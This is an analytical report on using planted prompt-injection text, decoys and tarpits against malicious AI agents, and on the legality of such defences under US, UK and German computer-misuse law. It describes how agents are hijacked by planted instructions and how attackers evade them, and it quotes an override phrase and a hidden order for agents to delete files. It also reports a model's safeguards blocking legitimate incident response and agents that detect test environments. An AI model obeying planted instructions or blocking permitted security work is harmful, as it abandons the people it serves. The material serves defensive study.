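Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, planted instructions on web pages to stop attacking agents. They gave agents disguised requests to collect personal details, write divisive comments or look for security holes on mock websites. The agents succeeded 78% of the time on unprotected pages and 9.1% of the time on protected ones. A plain instruction to refuse lowered the success rate only to 73.2%, and a legal warning only to 71.1%. Warnings worked much better in the *ScrapeBench* tests, but there they were in the user's own request. The successful text came from a program that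 generated many candidates and kept whichever worked best against a range of models and disguises.

The security company Tracebit sells decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in the company's earlier tests, the best agents took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the decoys gave about eight minutes' warning. Because an alarm may leave little time to act, the company put a short text in a decoy password to set off the attacking agent's safeguards, and called this text a context bomb.

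Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes tests of five models in an Amazon cloud account built to look like a real company's, with about 300 resources and ten possible attack routes. The agents started with low-level access. The table gives the share of runs in which the agents reached each result.

| | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack route completed, all models | 91% | 15% |
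| Full control of the account, all models | 57% | 5% |
| Full control and a lasting way back in, all models | 36% | 1% |
| Full control, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 0% |
| Full control, GLM 5.2 | 64% | 6% |
| Any route, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 0% |
| Any route, DeepSeek 4 Pro | 100% | 13% |
| Any route, Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 22% |

These effects are large, but the zeros are less certain than they look because the study had only 152 runs, about 15 for each model in each condition. An agent with a true success rate of 18% would still fail 15 times in a row about one time in twenty. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy, because the control account had no decoys. A decoy without the text probably does little to stop an agent, so the effect most likely comes from the text.

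Some agents still completed a smaller step, such as moving to another identity within the account, before they found the text. Every agent that completed a route also set off the alarm, which would at least have alerted the defender. Different companies' models often needed different texts to stop them, and a defender rarely knows which model will attack.

Cox announced these results on 13 July 2026. Bruce Schneier discussed them in August. Press reports in October described a separate study by the same company, with different traps.

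### Leading the agent astray

In October Tracebit widened the term "context bomb" to include false leads and pointless tasks. Its *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes the company's tests of nine traps, separately and together, on seven models. This time the control account had ordinary decoys, which makes the comparison fairer. Townsend's *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (2026) reports that the traps reduced attack success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive.

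The effects varied widely between models. One trap was a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. Some agents relied on it and skipped targets they could have broken into, but OpenAI's Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it. When Astra faced all nine traps, it completed fewer than half as many objectives and ran for nearly nine times as long. That running time includes work after it reached an objective, so the defender did not get nine times as long to respond.

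Tracebit also had difficulty building a convincing test. It says that some agents noticed the cloud environment was fake, while others found access that earlier agents had left behind. An agent that suspects a test may behave differently from one that is attacking a real company. Tracebit sells these defences, so independent evidence would help, but *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare systems that have decoys with equally secure systems that don't.

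Decoys don't always need planted instructions. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, exploited other weaknesses of language models, such as their limited memory. A later paper, *Rouxii* (2026), reports that this approach protected all eleven practice machines in their tests, mostly without prompt injection. Decoys that exploit these other weaknesses should keep working after developers train their models to ignore planted instructions.

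*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for misleading an attacker instead of refusing it. The attacker is a program that sends an AI system one prompt after another until one makes the system break its rules. A second model, called the judge, picks out the replies that look like successes, and the attacker checks up to *K* of them. If a share *η* of the judge's picks are real successes, the chance of finding at least one is at most 1 − (1 − *η*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

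Plain refusals help this attacker because the judge can easily discard them. This keeps *η* high, and with enough attempts the attacker's success can become almost certain. A harmless reply that looks like a success lowers *η*. If half the judge's picks are real, an attacker who checks ten will almost certainly find one, but if only 1% are real, the chance is below 10%. In the researchers' simulations, misleading replies lowered the maximum success rate by a factor of up to 100. They also nearly eliminated confirmed successes in tests with three real attack programs.

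The argument depends on checking taking a lot of time or resources, and the paper excludes attackers who can easily verify every attempt. An intruder in a network often can, because it can try any password it finds and learn at once whether it works. The result therefore supports misleading replies from a chatbot better than it supports fake passwords on a server.

### How attackers can respond

An attacker who knows about planted text can have a second model remove anything suspicious from each page before the agent reads it. When Lee and Park tried this, attacks succeeded 79% of the time for personal details and 84% for divisive comments, about as often as with no defence. The filter roughly tripled the time per page and raised the cost by 32%. A criminal with a valuable target would surely pay a third more, though Lee and Park call this a substantial economic barrier.

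They then found a way to disrupt the filter, which reduced the theft of personal details to 8%. The agents still produced divisive comments 97% of the time, but the comments were no longer about the article. The attacker in these tests did not adapt again, though a real one would.

Schneier (2026) writes in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that context bombs only work on agents with guardrails, and he expects more attackers to run models that have none. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran with reduced safeguards, so a context bomb might not have stopped them. Tracebit had not tested any uncensored models by July.

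The kill switch results are more encouraging. Lee and Park tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 modified to remove its refusals. With the kill switch in place, the attacks failed completely in two of the three tasks, and in the third their success rate fell from 86% to 23%. The researchers think the model was following the page's instructions, which doesn't require reluctance to do harm. But this result comes from one fairly old model, and newer ones may be better at ignoring instructions from strangers.

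Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues report that the attack agent Rouxii correctly identified 97% of a set of publicly available decoy systems when its makers told it what to look for, compared with 19% without that help. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) let agents skip machines that looked like decoys, and the agents used the effort they saved to break into real machines.

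This suspicion can also help the defender, because a wary attacker may fall for fewer traps but also miss some opportunities. Cox reports that agents warned about possible deception were significantly less likely to do the worst damage, and that the fake security report worked by making agents avoid real targets.

Planted text is therefore useful as an extra layer of defence, though its effect will probably fade as attackers learn about it. It is easy to install, so a defender who keeps the ordinary protections in place loses little if it stops working.

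### Who else could be stopped

The defender's own AI tools are the most likely to be stopped by mistake. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects other companies' models but not the ones the defender uses. It also argues that an attacker tends to read every password it can find, whereas an agent fixing a fault reads only the one it needs. That argument is reasonable for repair work, but a security tool's job may require it to search everything.

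Safety filters can block defenders even without planted text. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the July attack with a leading American model, the model's safeguards blocked the work. The company complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Fortune (2026), and switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could use without those restrictions. Text planted to trigger the same filters would also appear in the attack records, so it could stop the investigators as well as the intruder.

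A single planted text can keep causing refusals long after an AI system first reads it. zabuqasem, in *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, summarises Nick Frichette's demonstration of a flaw that Anthropic has since fixed. The text stayed in the saved conversation, so the model refused every later request, possibly without the user knowing why, until someone removed the text or started a new conversation.

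Authorised testers use the same kind of agents that criminals use. In penetration testing, a company pays experts to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 81 papers on automating this work, nearly all about language models. Tracebit's test agents were playing the role of authorised testers, and the planted text still stopped them.

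AI companies make exceptions for security professionals. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked by Anthropic's filter and getting approval a few days after applying. But approval may not help against a context bomb. Anthropic had given Tracebit a similar exception for Claude Opus 4.8, and that model still fell from 93% to zero.

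The tester can resolve this with the client, so the larger risk is that the client misreads the result. The client might conclude that its systems are secure when the agent stopped only because of a planted instruction, which a human attacker could have ignored.

Users whose agents stray into the text are harder to protect, because they have no contract with the defender and may not know the text exists. The risk depends mostly on where the text is. Lee and Park found that their kill switch cut a harmless agent's success rate on ordinary web tasks by about two-thirds, from 13.1% to 4.4%. A gentler wording caused no significant loss, but it also made three of the models they tested less likely to refuse malicious requests.

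Lee and Park would accept the harm to ordinary agents for stronger protection, and they suggest using the text only on sensitive pages, such as member directories. But a member may have a good reason to send an agent to a directory, for instance to find a colleague's phone number. The trade-off is much better in a private password store, where a stranger's agent has little reason to be.

### Could an innocent user lose an account?

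If planted text makes a model appear to be discussing something forbidden, the AI provider might blame the user. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a defender's text caused an innocent person to lose an account. The closest reports are unverified complaints on company forums.

In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says OpenAI closed an account for "Cyber Abuse" after the recruiter pasted in the CVs of candidates for security jobs. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter. If the recruiter is right about the cause, text that other people wrote for honest reasons was enough to get the account closed.

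A second complaint, *Paying customer blocked by automated False Positive (Antigravity/Gemini CLI)*, comes from a Google customer who lost access right after asking an AI to read a shop's privacy policy. This is weaker evidence, because Google said it suspected resale or third-party tools, and the timing may have been a coincidence.

The danger is still plausible. Anthropic's warnings to business customers depend on how many apparent violations it detects across the whole account, so one agent that repeatedly reads planted text could cause trouble for its user's colleagues, who have never seen the text. A defender can reduce the risk by asking the agent to stop in words that don't make its user look like a criminal. That may work less well, but losing an account could harm an innocent user far more than a failed task would.

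### Striking the machine behind the agent

The active mode of Mantis goes well beyond stopping an attack. Pasquini and colleagues write that a defender who controls the attacker's computer can collect intelligence, seize the machine or use it to enter the attacker's network. They tested this only in isolated environments, and acknowledged that ethical and legal concerns limit where anyone could use it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also got agents to run untrusted code, which could give a defender similar access. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues write that such methods "can be considered a form of hack-back" and are therefore not generally applicable.

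Stopping an agent and taking over the machine it runs on both affect someone else's computer, since the model isn't running on the defender's server, but a takeover can do far more damage. Stopping the agent ends the intrusion and leaves its operator's files as they were, so the operator loses only the work of one attack. A defender who takes over the machine commits a second intrusion and can read or delete everything on it, including files that have nothing to do with the attack.

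The machine may also belong to another victim, such as the Modal customer whose application the July agents used as a base. Mantis would not have distinguished that victim's machine from an attacker's, because breaking into a decoy shows that an agent is hostile but not who owns the computer it is running on.

Victims may be able to learn about an attacker without a counterstrike. After the July attack, the security company HiddenLayer found two public repositories where the agent had stored its working material, and retrieved 510 of the 544 items. Pasquini and colleagues set up decoys that require an agent to fill in forms or explain a request before the decoy grants it. About 90% of the time, they could identify from the answers which of 15 models was attacking. This method won't identify the person responsible and may fail with an unreleased model, but a victim could use it to work out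 which AI company to call.

Some traps make an agent waste computing power, which goes further than stopping it but not as far as taking over its machine. One of the October traps gave agents real code-breaking work. A criminal who pays for that work has little ground for complaint, but if the agent is running on a hijacked computer, the computer's owner may have to pay. This risk is much lower for traps that waste a little of the agent's time than for traps designed to run up the largest possible bill.

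## When a defence breaks United States computer-misuse law

A defender who takes control of an attacker's machine, as Mantis can in its active mode, enters a computer without permission and probably commits a crime under the CFAA. Most defenders only put text or pictures on their own systems, where an AI system collects them. The CFAA's damage provision best fits this kind of sabotage, and a person can violate it without accessing a computer.

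### The damage offence

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. The quotations are from the official text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site.

Almost every computer is a "protected computer", because the definition covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including many abroad. The definition has no exception for criminals' computers.

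The statute defines damage broadly, as any harm to the "integrity or availability" of data, software or a system. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), where a union had flooded a homebuilder with phone calls and emails, a federal appeals court held that a transmission causes damage if it "diminishes a plaintiff's ability to use data or a system", so even a temporary disruption can count. Copying confidential information generally doesn't count as damage, because the original remains intact and usable.

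To commit the offence, a defender must knowingly transmit something with the purpose of causing damage. Recklessness is not enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023). It cites *QVC v. Resultly*, in which the television retailer QVC sued over a crawler that had overloaded its website. The purpose requirement makes it hard to hold a careless crawler operator liable, and it also protects a defender who breaks something by accident.

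The words "without authorization" apply to the damage, so the computer owner's consent to receive the transmission is not enough. Cohen and colleagues describe *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a carmaker's remote software update damaged a vehicle's system. Owners who welcome updates in general don't agree to ones that break the car. The court let the claim proceed although the damage was apparently unintended, so judges may not always apply the intent requirement strictly at an early stage of a case.

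### Loss, penalties and the $5,000 threshold

Loss, a separate term, means a victim's reasonable costs, such as the cost of responding to the offence or restoring data, and revenue lost because a service was interrupted. Courts disagree about whether response costs count if there was no interruption.

The basic offence carries up to a year in prison, and a prosecutor does not have to prove any loss. A first offence becomes a felony, with up to ten years in prison, if it causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year or another listed harm, such as physical injury, a threat to public safety, or damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. If a hidden order to delete files damaged ten such computers within a year, it could therefore lead to a felony charge even if every victim restored the files within minutes.

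Private victims can sue only if they too can show $5,000 of loss or one of the other listed harms. Damage to ten computers is not a ground for a civil suit. A programmer who loses an afternoon's work will rarely qualify. Prosecutors can add up losses from a related course of conduct across many computers, but the statute does not let private plaintiffs do so in the same way.

The CFAA also punishes attempts. Nobody has shown that an agent deleted anything because of jqwik 1.10.0, but a lack of proven deletions would not by itself rule out a charge against someone who released a similar library intending agents to obey it.

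### Offences that require access

Other parts of the CFAA apply only if the offender accesses a computer. One forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Two others cover intentional access without authorization that causes damage, even if the damage was unintended.

The leading case on authorization is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence-plate database in return for money, although his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to retrieve those records, even though he did so for a bad reason. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down": a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular part of it such as a folder. A commentary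 in Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that the Court did not decide whether a closed gate must be a technical barrier or whether a written policy is enough.

This test favours defenders who only plant text. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article about text that third parties leave for agents, Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, observes that the writer does not pass through a gate, because the text is in the writer's own content and the agent reads it with valid permission. Khanna concludes that the CFAA has a gap that leaves such attacks uncovered. That seems right for the access offences, but the damage offence does not require passing through a gate, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), the report of an expert workshop, had already noted about attacks on AI generally. The gap is therefore smaller than the article suggests, at least when the text causes damage.

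Much other scholarship concerns people who attack a model by typing to it. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a user who gets around a model's content restrictions has bypassed a code-based barrier. He compares this to SQL injection, in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary input. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view, that it is a stretch to call it hacking when someone asks an AI questions and it answers them.

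Kilovaty's theory might extend to defenders if an agent's training to ignore strangers' instructions also counts as a gate. But the offence he discusses requires the offender to obtain information, and a defender who tells an agent to stop or to delete files obtains none. A decoy that gets an agent to reveal which model it runs on would come closer to the offence, though the agent gives the answer voluntarily.

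### Whether publishing text is a transmission

The CFAA does not define transmission, and courts have interpreted the term broadly. The Congressional Research Service lists software updates, embedded malicious code and physical media such as compact discs as examples. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2002), it was enough that the defendant put code into a computer system and the code later reached handheld computers. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors cites an instruction to delete information as an example of a command.

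One judge has suggested a narrower reading of the law. In 2008 Boston's transit authority tried to stop three MIT students from giving a conference talk about how to ride the subway free, arguing that the talk would transmit damaging information. At a hearing in the case, *MBTA v. Anderson*, Judge George O'Toole said that publishing something to an audience was probably not a transmission. He also thought that "information" should have a technical meaning, because it appears beside "program", "code" and "command" in the statute. The case ended without a written opinion on the point.

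Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) discuss that hearing in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, the most detailed study of prompt injection under the CFAA. They focus on users who attack a model directly, but also cover text that someone plants for a model to find. They think liability is less certain for planted text, because an innocent user's AI system fetches it and that user is arguably the one who transmits it.

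This argument has a weakness, because the offence covers anyone who *causes* a transmission. A web server sends a page when a visitor requests it, and an owner who writes a page for AI agents expects some of them to request it. Albert and colleagues themselves cite a case in which a court accepted that a company made a knowing transmission when it placed a cookie, a small file, on a visitor's computer. Servers normally send cookies, like pages, in response to a visitor's request.

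Whether plain English can be a command is a separate problem. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which a violent man buys a television advertisement containing a hidden sound that makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location. The sound could be a command to a protected computer, or an ordinary use of the voice control that the device's owner had switched on. Calo and colleagues found the arguments about equally strong.

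Their article predates web-browsing agents, but it fits defenders better than much of the later work because the man never logs in to anything. They also worried that if altering a stop sign to fool a driverless car is a crime, a court might struggle to explain why wearing make-up that fools a facial-recognition camera is lawful. A court that treated every text capable of influencing an agent as a command would have a similar problem, because even a notice asking agents to leave would count as one. The person who wrote the notice would then have to rely on the requirements of damage and intent for protection.

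Courts could prefer the narrow view because of free speech concerns. Albert and colleagues doubt that a prosecution over a sentence like "Ignore your instructions" would survive a First Amendment challenge. But they also cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court distinguished information that people can consider from instructions meant to be followed mechanically. Courts would probably be more sympathetic to a visible notice than to jqwik's hidden order.

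### Whether the agent's own choice breaks causation

Khanna also questions whether the defender caused the damage, since the text does nothing unless the agent decides to act on it. The nearest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had released a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military networks without further direction from him. But that program could only follow its code, while an agent may refuse to act on the text, as Claude Code did with jqwik.

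The difference probably matters less than it appears. In criminal law, another person's free and informed decision can break the chain of causation. An agent is not a person in law, and the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping agent a tool. Planted text also works by getting the agent to mistake a stranger's words for a legitimate instruction. Even a human assistant tricked this way into deleting files would not have made an informed choice, and the trickster would still be responsible even if the assistant could have checked first.

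The defender's argument is stronger when an agent does something the defender did not ask for. If the text tells the agent to stop and it wipes the disk, the defender has a good case that they neither foresaw nor intended the deletion. Albert and colleagues point out that AI systems sometimes behave in ways their developers did not expect, so it can be hard to prove that a particular prompt caused a particular failure. This is easier with a coding agent, because its log may show the instruction immediately before the deletion.

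### What a warning can prove

Consent to damage would ordinarily have to come from the user or the computer's owner. A defender might argue that anyone who sends an agent past a clear warning has given that consent, but the person whose files are at risk may never have seen the warning, even if the agent read it. An agent that disregards a website's rules is also a poor representative of the user or the owner.

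Reading *Van Buren* to mean that written terms can make access unauthorized would not help a website's owner much either. The terms might make the agent's visit unauthorized, but they would not authorize the owner to damage the visitor's computer. The damage offence does not require the victim to have behaved well.

A warning can also be evidence of intent, but what it shows depends on the defence. If a site owner uses robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay out of a tarpit, that is some evidence that the owner wanted to keep them away, since someone who wanted to waste as much of their time as possible would not have warned them. But a developer's warning that a library contains an instruction for agents to delete files mostly proves that the developer knew what the instruction was for.

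### Five defences against the elements

The table applies the damage offence to five defences. No court has ruled on these facts, so the answers are estimates of how a court might rule.

| | Knowing transmission | Damage | Purpose of causing damage | Permission from the computer's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a crawler | Yes, if the server replies | **Almost certainly none** | No | Not needed |
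| Tarpit | Probably | **Doubtful** | Depends on why the owner runs it | None, though the crawler requests each page |
| Poisoned images | **Doubtful** | Possible, if the model gets worse | Yes for Nightshade, less clearly for Glaze | None, though the developer chose to copy them |
| Order to delete a user's files | Probably | Yes, if the agent obeys | Yes | **None, unless a warning counts** |
| Instruction that halts an intruder | Probably | **Doubtful** | Only if halting counts as damage | None |

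Blocking a crawler leaves it working exactly as it did before. It loses only its access to the site, where the data belongs to the owner who blocked it. Blocking is riskier for an intermediary. Calo and colleagues describe *Fink v. Time Warner Cable* (2011), in which an internet provider had interrupted its customers' file-sharing connections. The court accepted that this could violate the CFAA even without a malicious aim, because the customers said it had reduced a service they were paying for. A site owner who closes connections to their own server has not promised the crawler any service.

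For tarpits, the doubtful element of the offence is damage. Courts have treated floods of unwanted traffic as damage, but in those cases the victim had not requested the traffic. In *United States v. Carlson* (2006), for instance, the defendant directed thousands of emails at a single address. A tarpit sends a page only when the crawler requests one, and the crawler's operator can limit how many it requests. Even the flood of pages that OpenAI's crawler fetched from Dan Silvers's fake company probably had little effect on the crawler's other work.

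A small scraping company that exhausted its budget in a tarpit would have a better argument, although paying for useless work is not quite the same as having a computer that works less well. The case might then depend on purpose. An owner who runs Iocaine to keep bots away from real pages can explain it as protection, but one who says they want to cause AI companies "real pain", as Nepenthes's developer did, makes intent to harm easier to prove. Sending a page that crashes the visitor's browser, as Iocaine's developer says he did to some trapped visitors, is much closer to the offence, because a crashed browser is plainly unavailable and the page is designed to crash it.

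**Poisoned images.** *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concluded that a customer who deliberately feeds bad examples to an AI service would probably violate the damage offence, because poisoning the model corrupts the system. An artist who posts poisoned images on a portfolio site is in a different position, because the developer's own crawler collects the images without the artist sending them.

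It is also uncertain whether a picture is the kind of material the law covers. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) suggests that prosecutors could treat an altered image as code because a computer eventually converts it into code. That interpretation might be too broad under Judge O'Toole's reading. Albert and colleagues consider the theory that someone who poisons training data uses the unwitting developer to reach the model, but they call it novel and don't know whether a court would accept it.

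Another defence for an artist is that it would be very hard to show that a single portfolio damaged the model, because spoiling a common concept in a very large dataset takes thousands of altered pictures. Using Glaze carries even less legal risk. It is meant to stop models imitating one artist, and a model that fails to copy a style it never learned is hard to describe as impaired.

Poison Fountain's organizers would find it much harder to deny intent, because they have said they want to "inflict damage" on AI systems, which is very close to the wording of the offence. We don't know whether their material has damaged anything, but the CFAA also covers attempt and conspiracy. A website owner who knowingly passes the material to crawlers could be accused of taking part.

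Calo and colleagues offer the opposite analogy. They imagine teenagers who teach a lender's crowdsourced model that skateboarders are cautious people, so that one of them can get a loan. The lender had invited the public to rate pictures, and the teenagers arguably just followed its badly designed rules. Calo and colleagues compare this to *United States v. Kane*, in which a court would not apply the CFAA to a gambler who had exploited a flaw in a video poker machine. A developer that crawls the open web invites contributions less explicitly, but it has also chosen to rely on strangers if it trains on whatever its crawler finds.

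**An order to delete files** is the clearest violation of the five if an agent obeys it. Deletion impairs data, and whoever wrote the order wants the agent to carry it out. An order inside a software library almost certainly counts as a transmission, since updates that carry harmful code are a standard example. Text on a web page is a little less certain to count, for the reasons that troubled the judge in Boston.

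The main remaining question is whether the user authorized the deletion. The library's author may argue that the user chose to install it despite its notice about agents, but ignoring a general objection to agents is not permission to delete files. The argument would be stronger if the author had stated the order explicitly in advance and the user had clearly accepted it, but that would defeat most of the order's purpose.

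Suppose an attacking agent reads text planted in a decoy password on a company's server and refuses to continue. Its operator has lost the use of the agent for that attack, which could count as an impairment of availability under the broad test in *Pulte Homes*. However, the text has changed no files, and the operator can start a new conversation. If the text works by triggering the model's safeguards, the model has also done what its developer trained it to do, which makes it harder to call the refusal damage.

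The practical risk is small in any case. An intruder who sued would have to admit to the intrusion, and a prosecutor would have little reason to take the intruder's side. The owner of a hijacked computer would be a more sympathetic plaintiff, but would usually be glad that the agent had stopped. The owner might feel differently if a trap had made the agent do expensive work.

### No exception for self-defence

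The CFAA's only exception for protective activity covers lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A company under attack gets no exemption, however clear the attack is. The Congressional Research Service reports that members of Congress have introduced bills on hacking back. Such bills would be less necessary if victims already had a general right to hack back.

A defendant could still rely on general criminal defences, the most promising of which is necessity. It excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm when no reasonable lawful alternative exists. Its standing in federal law is uncertain, since the Supreme Court left open in 2001 whether federal courts may recognise the defence when a statute doesn't provide for it.

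Even a court willing to consider this defence would ask what else the defender could have done. Hugging Face stopped the July attack by cutting network access, so the defence would probably fail for a counterstrike meant only to stop the attack. Someone who entered another computer to delete stolen private data before it spread would have a better case, because disconnecting one's own network does not bring the data back. The defence seems unlikely to cover jqwik's order, because Link faced no imminent harm from any particular user and could have published a request instead.

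Ordinary self-defence and defence of property fit less well because they developed mainly around physical force. They might help a defender explain why stopping an intruder was reasonable, but they would be an uncertain justification for damaging a third party's computer.

Good motives are not a substitute for authorisation. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but Albert and colleagues point out that the department can change this policy, and the policy does not stop private lawsuits. It would also do little for a defender who was trying to stop an agent rather than study it.

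In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order seems aimed at criminals who deploy AI agents. Read literally, it might also cover a defender who gets somebody else's agent to delete files, since the defender would be using the agent to do the damage.

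### No reported case against a defender

Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) also calls how the CFAA applies to attacks on AI a significant open question. Cohen and colleagues, Albert and colleagues, and Khanna do not report any prosecution or civil suit against a defender for running a tarpit, poisoning data or planting instructions.

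In 2024 OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit. But an AI company that sued an artist or a small website over poisoned data would have to show how it got the data and what the data did to its model, and it might not want to explain either in public. A business that sued because an agent had deleted its files would have much less to hide.

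## Computer-misuse law in Britain, Germany and the European Union

Outside the United States, a defender may face a stricter law than the CFAA. British law punishes recklessness as well as intent, even when no harm follows. German law requires intent, and its general rules on self-defence and necessity can make an otherwise criminal act lawful.

### Britain: recklessness is enough

Britain's main anti-hacking statute is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Section 3 applies to anyone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that it is unauthorised, and intends to impair the computer's operation, hinder access to a program or data, or make data less reliable. Recklessness about any of these results is enough without intent. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

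An act is unauthorised if the person doing it is not responsible for the computer and lacks consent from anyone who is. Site owners are responsible for their own servers, so they can block a crawler without committing an offence, even though the block hinders access to data. "Doing an act" includes causing one, so if a defender plants an instruction on a web page that gets an agent to delete files, a prosecutor can argue that the defender caused the deletion. The prosecutor does not have to show that the page counts as a "transmission", the element of the American offence that is awkward to apply here.

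In English law, someone is reckless if they know of a risk and take it when that is unreasonable in the circumstances they know about. The House of Lords settled this in *R v G* in 2003. The American offence requires a purpose of causing damage, so a developer who plants a deletion command as a protest, expecting every well-designed agent to refuse it, could at least argue that they lacked that purpose. In England, the developer would have to explain why it was reasonable to risk an agent obeying the command.

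Defenders with better motives may also be reckless. Lee and Park's kill switch hindered a harmless agent as well as harmful ones. Someone who knew this and put similar text on a public page could be reckless about customers' agents. A company that kept the text in a private password store would be taking a much smaller risk for a good reason, and a court would probably not call that reckless.

Section 3 also covers temporary impairment. The defender need not have a particular computer in mind, so the section can apply to material left for any agent that finds it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anything stopped working, because the offence is complete once someone does the act with the required state of mind.

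The reference to the reliability of data fits data poisoning better than the CFAA's wording does. An artist who posts Nightshade pictures might reply that the developer consented, because its crawler fetched them. *DPP v Lennon* (2006) concerned a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company with an email address consents to ordinary messages but not to a flood meant to disrupt its system. Similarly, a company that crawls the web presumably consents to receiving bad pages, but perhaps not to pages made to damage its models. The artist still has a better case than the teenager, because the company collected the pictures itself.

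Section 3A also makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a section 3 offence. The maximum sentence for supplying it is two years in prison.

The Act contains no exception for self-defence. A defender would have to rely on the general law, which allows reasonable force to prevent crime or protect property. Courts developed those rules for physical force, and it is unclear whether a sentence in a decoy file counts as force. It would be strange if the law let someone physically restrain a burglar but not use a written instruction to stop the burglar's software. A court could avoid that result by finding that the defender had acted only on their own computer.

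### The proposed British defence for security research

In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities" (Computer Weekly, 2025). In the King's Speech in May 2026, the government announced plans to amend the Act. Over the summer it confirmed that the reform would come in a National Security Bill, according to *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*, a statement from the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for the change. In late November, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reported that the government was expected to introduce the bill in 2027, so researchers do not yet have this defence.

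As of May, the plans were also very narrow. According to people briefed on them, quoted in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, and would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness. Officials said about 300 people, or 0.4% of the sector's skilled workforce, had that accreditation. Researchers would also have to run the tests personally, and the plans did not address tests run by AI agents. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

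Such a defence would not cover any of the measures that website owners, artists and maintainers use against AI systems. Planted instructions and poisoned pictures are meant to stop something from working, unlike scanning, which looks for weaknesses and leaves the system working. Hacking back would remain a crime, since the plans exclude even entering an attacker's systems to study them. The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover.

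British security companies already rely to some extent on prosecutors' good sense. One researcher told The Record about entering a criminal's network during an investigation and then raising the legal risk with a senior police officer. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. That reassurance is probably realistic for someone who stops a criminal's agent, but someone who has wiped a customer's files can't rely on it.

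### Germany: altering data and computer sabotage

Section 303a of the *German Criminal Code* (1998) covers anyone who "unlawfully deletes, suppresses, renders unusable or alters data", as translated in UNODC's *Base de Datos de Legislación*, a United Nations database of criminal laws. The maximum sentence is two years, and attempts are also punishable.

Section 303b, on computer sabotage, applies when someone significantly disrupts data processing that is of substantial importance to another person. The person must cause the disruption by committing the section 303a offence, damaging equipment, or entering or transmitting data with intent to disadvantage someone, according to the German text in Hochschule Mittweida's *§ 303b Computersabotage*. The maximum prison sentence is normally three years. If the processing is important to a business or public authority, the maximum is five years, or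 ten in especially serious cases, such as those that cause major financial loss.

Both offences require intent, but German courts find intent when a person sees that a result is possible and accepts it. This standard is close to English recklessness. The main difference is that someone who recognises the danger but seriously trusts that nothing will happen lacks intent in Germany, though they might still be reckless in England.

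German courts have also been less willing to treat brief interruptions as criminal. In 2006 a Frankfurt appeal court acquitted the organiser of an online protest that slowed Lufthansa's website for about two hours, partly because a short loss of access did not amount to suppressing data. The following year the German parliament added the wording about transmitting data to section 303b, so the organiser of a similar protest might now be guilty if the disruption was significant. A tarpit owner who wants to hurt an AI company sends data with a hostile purpose, but one tarpit is unlikely to disrupt a large crawler significantly.

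### Self-defence and necessity in Germany

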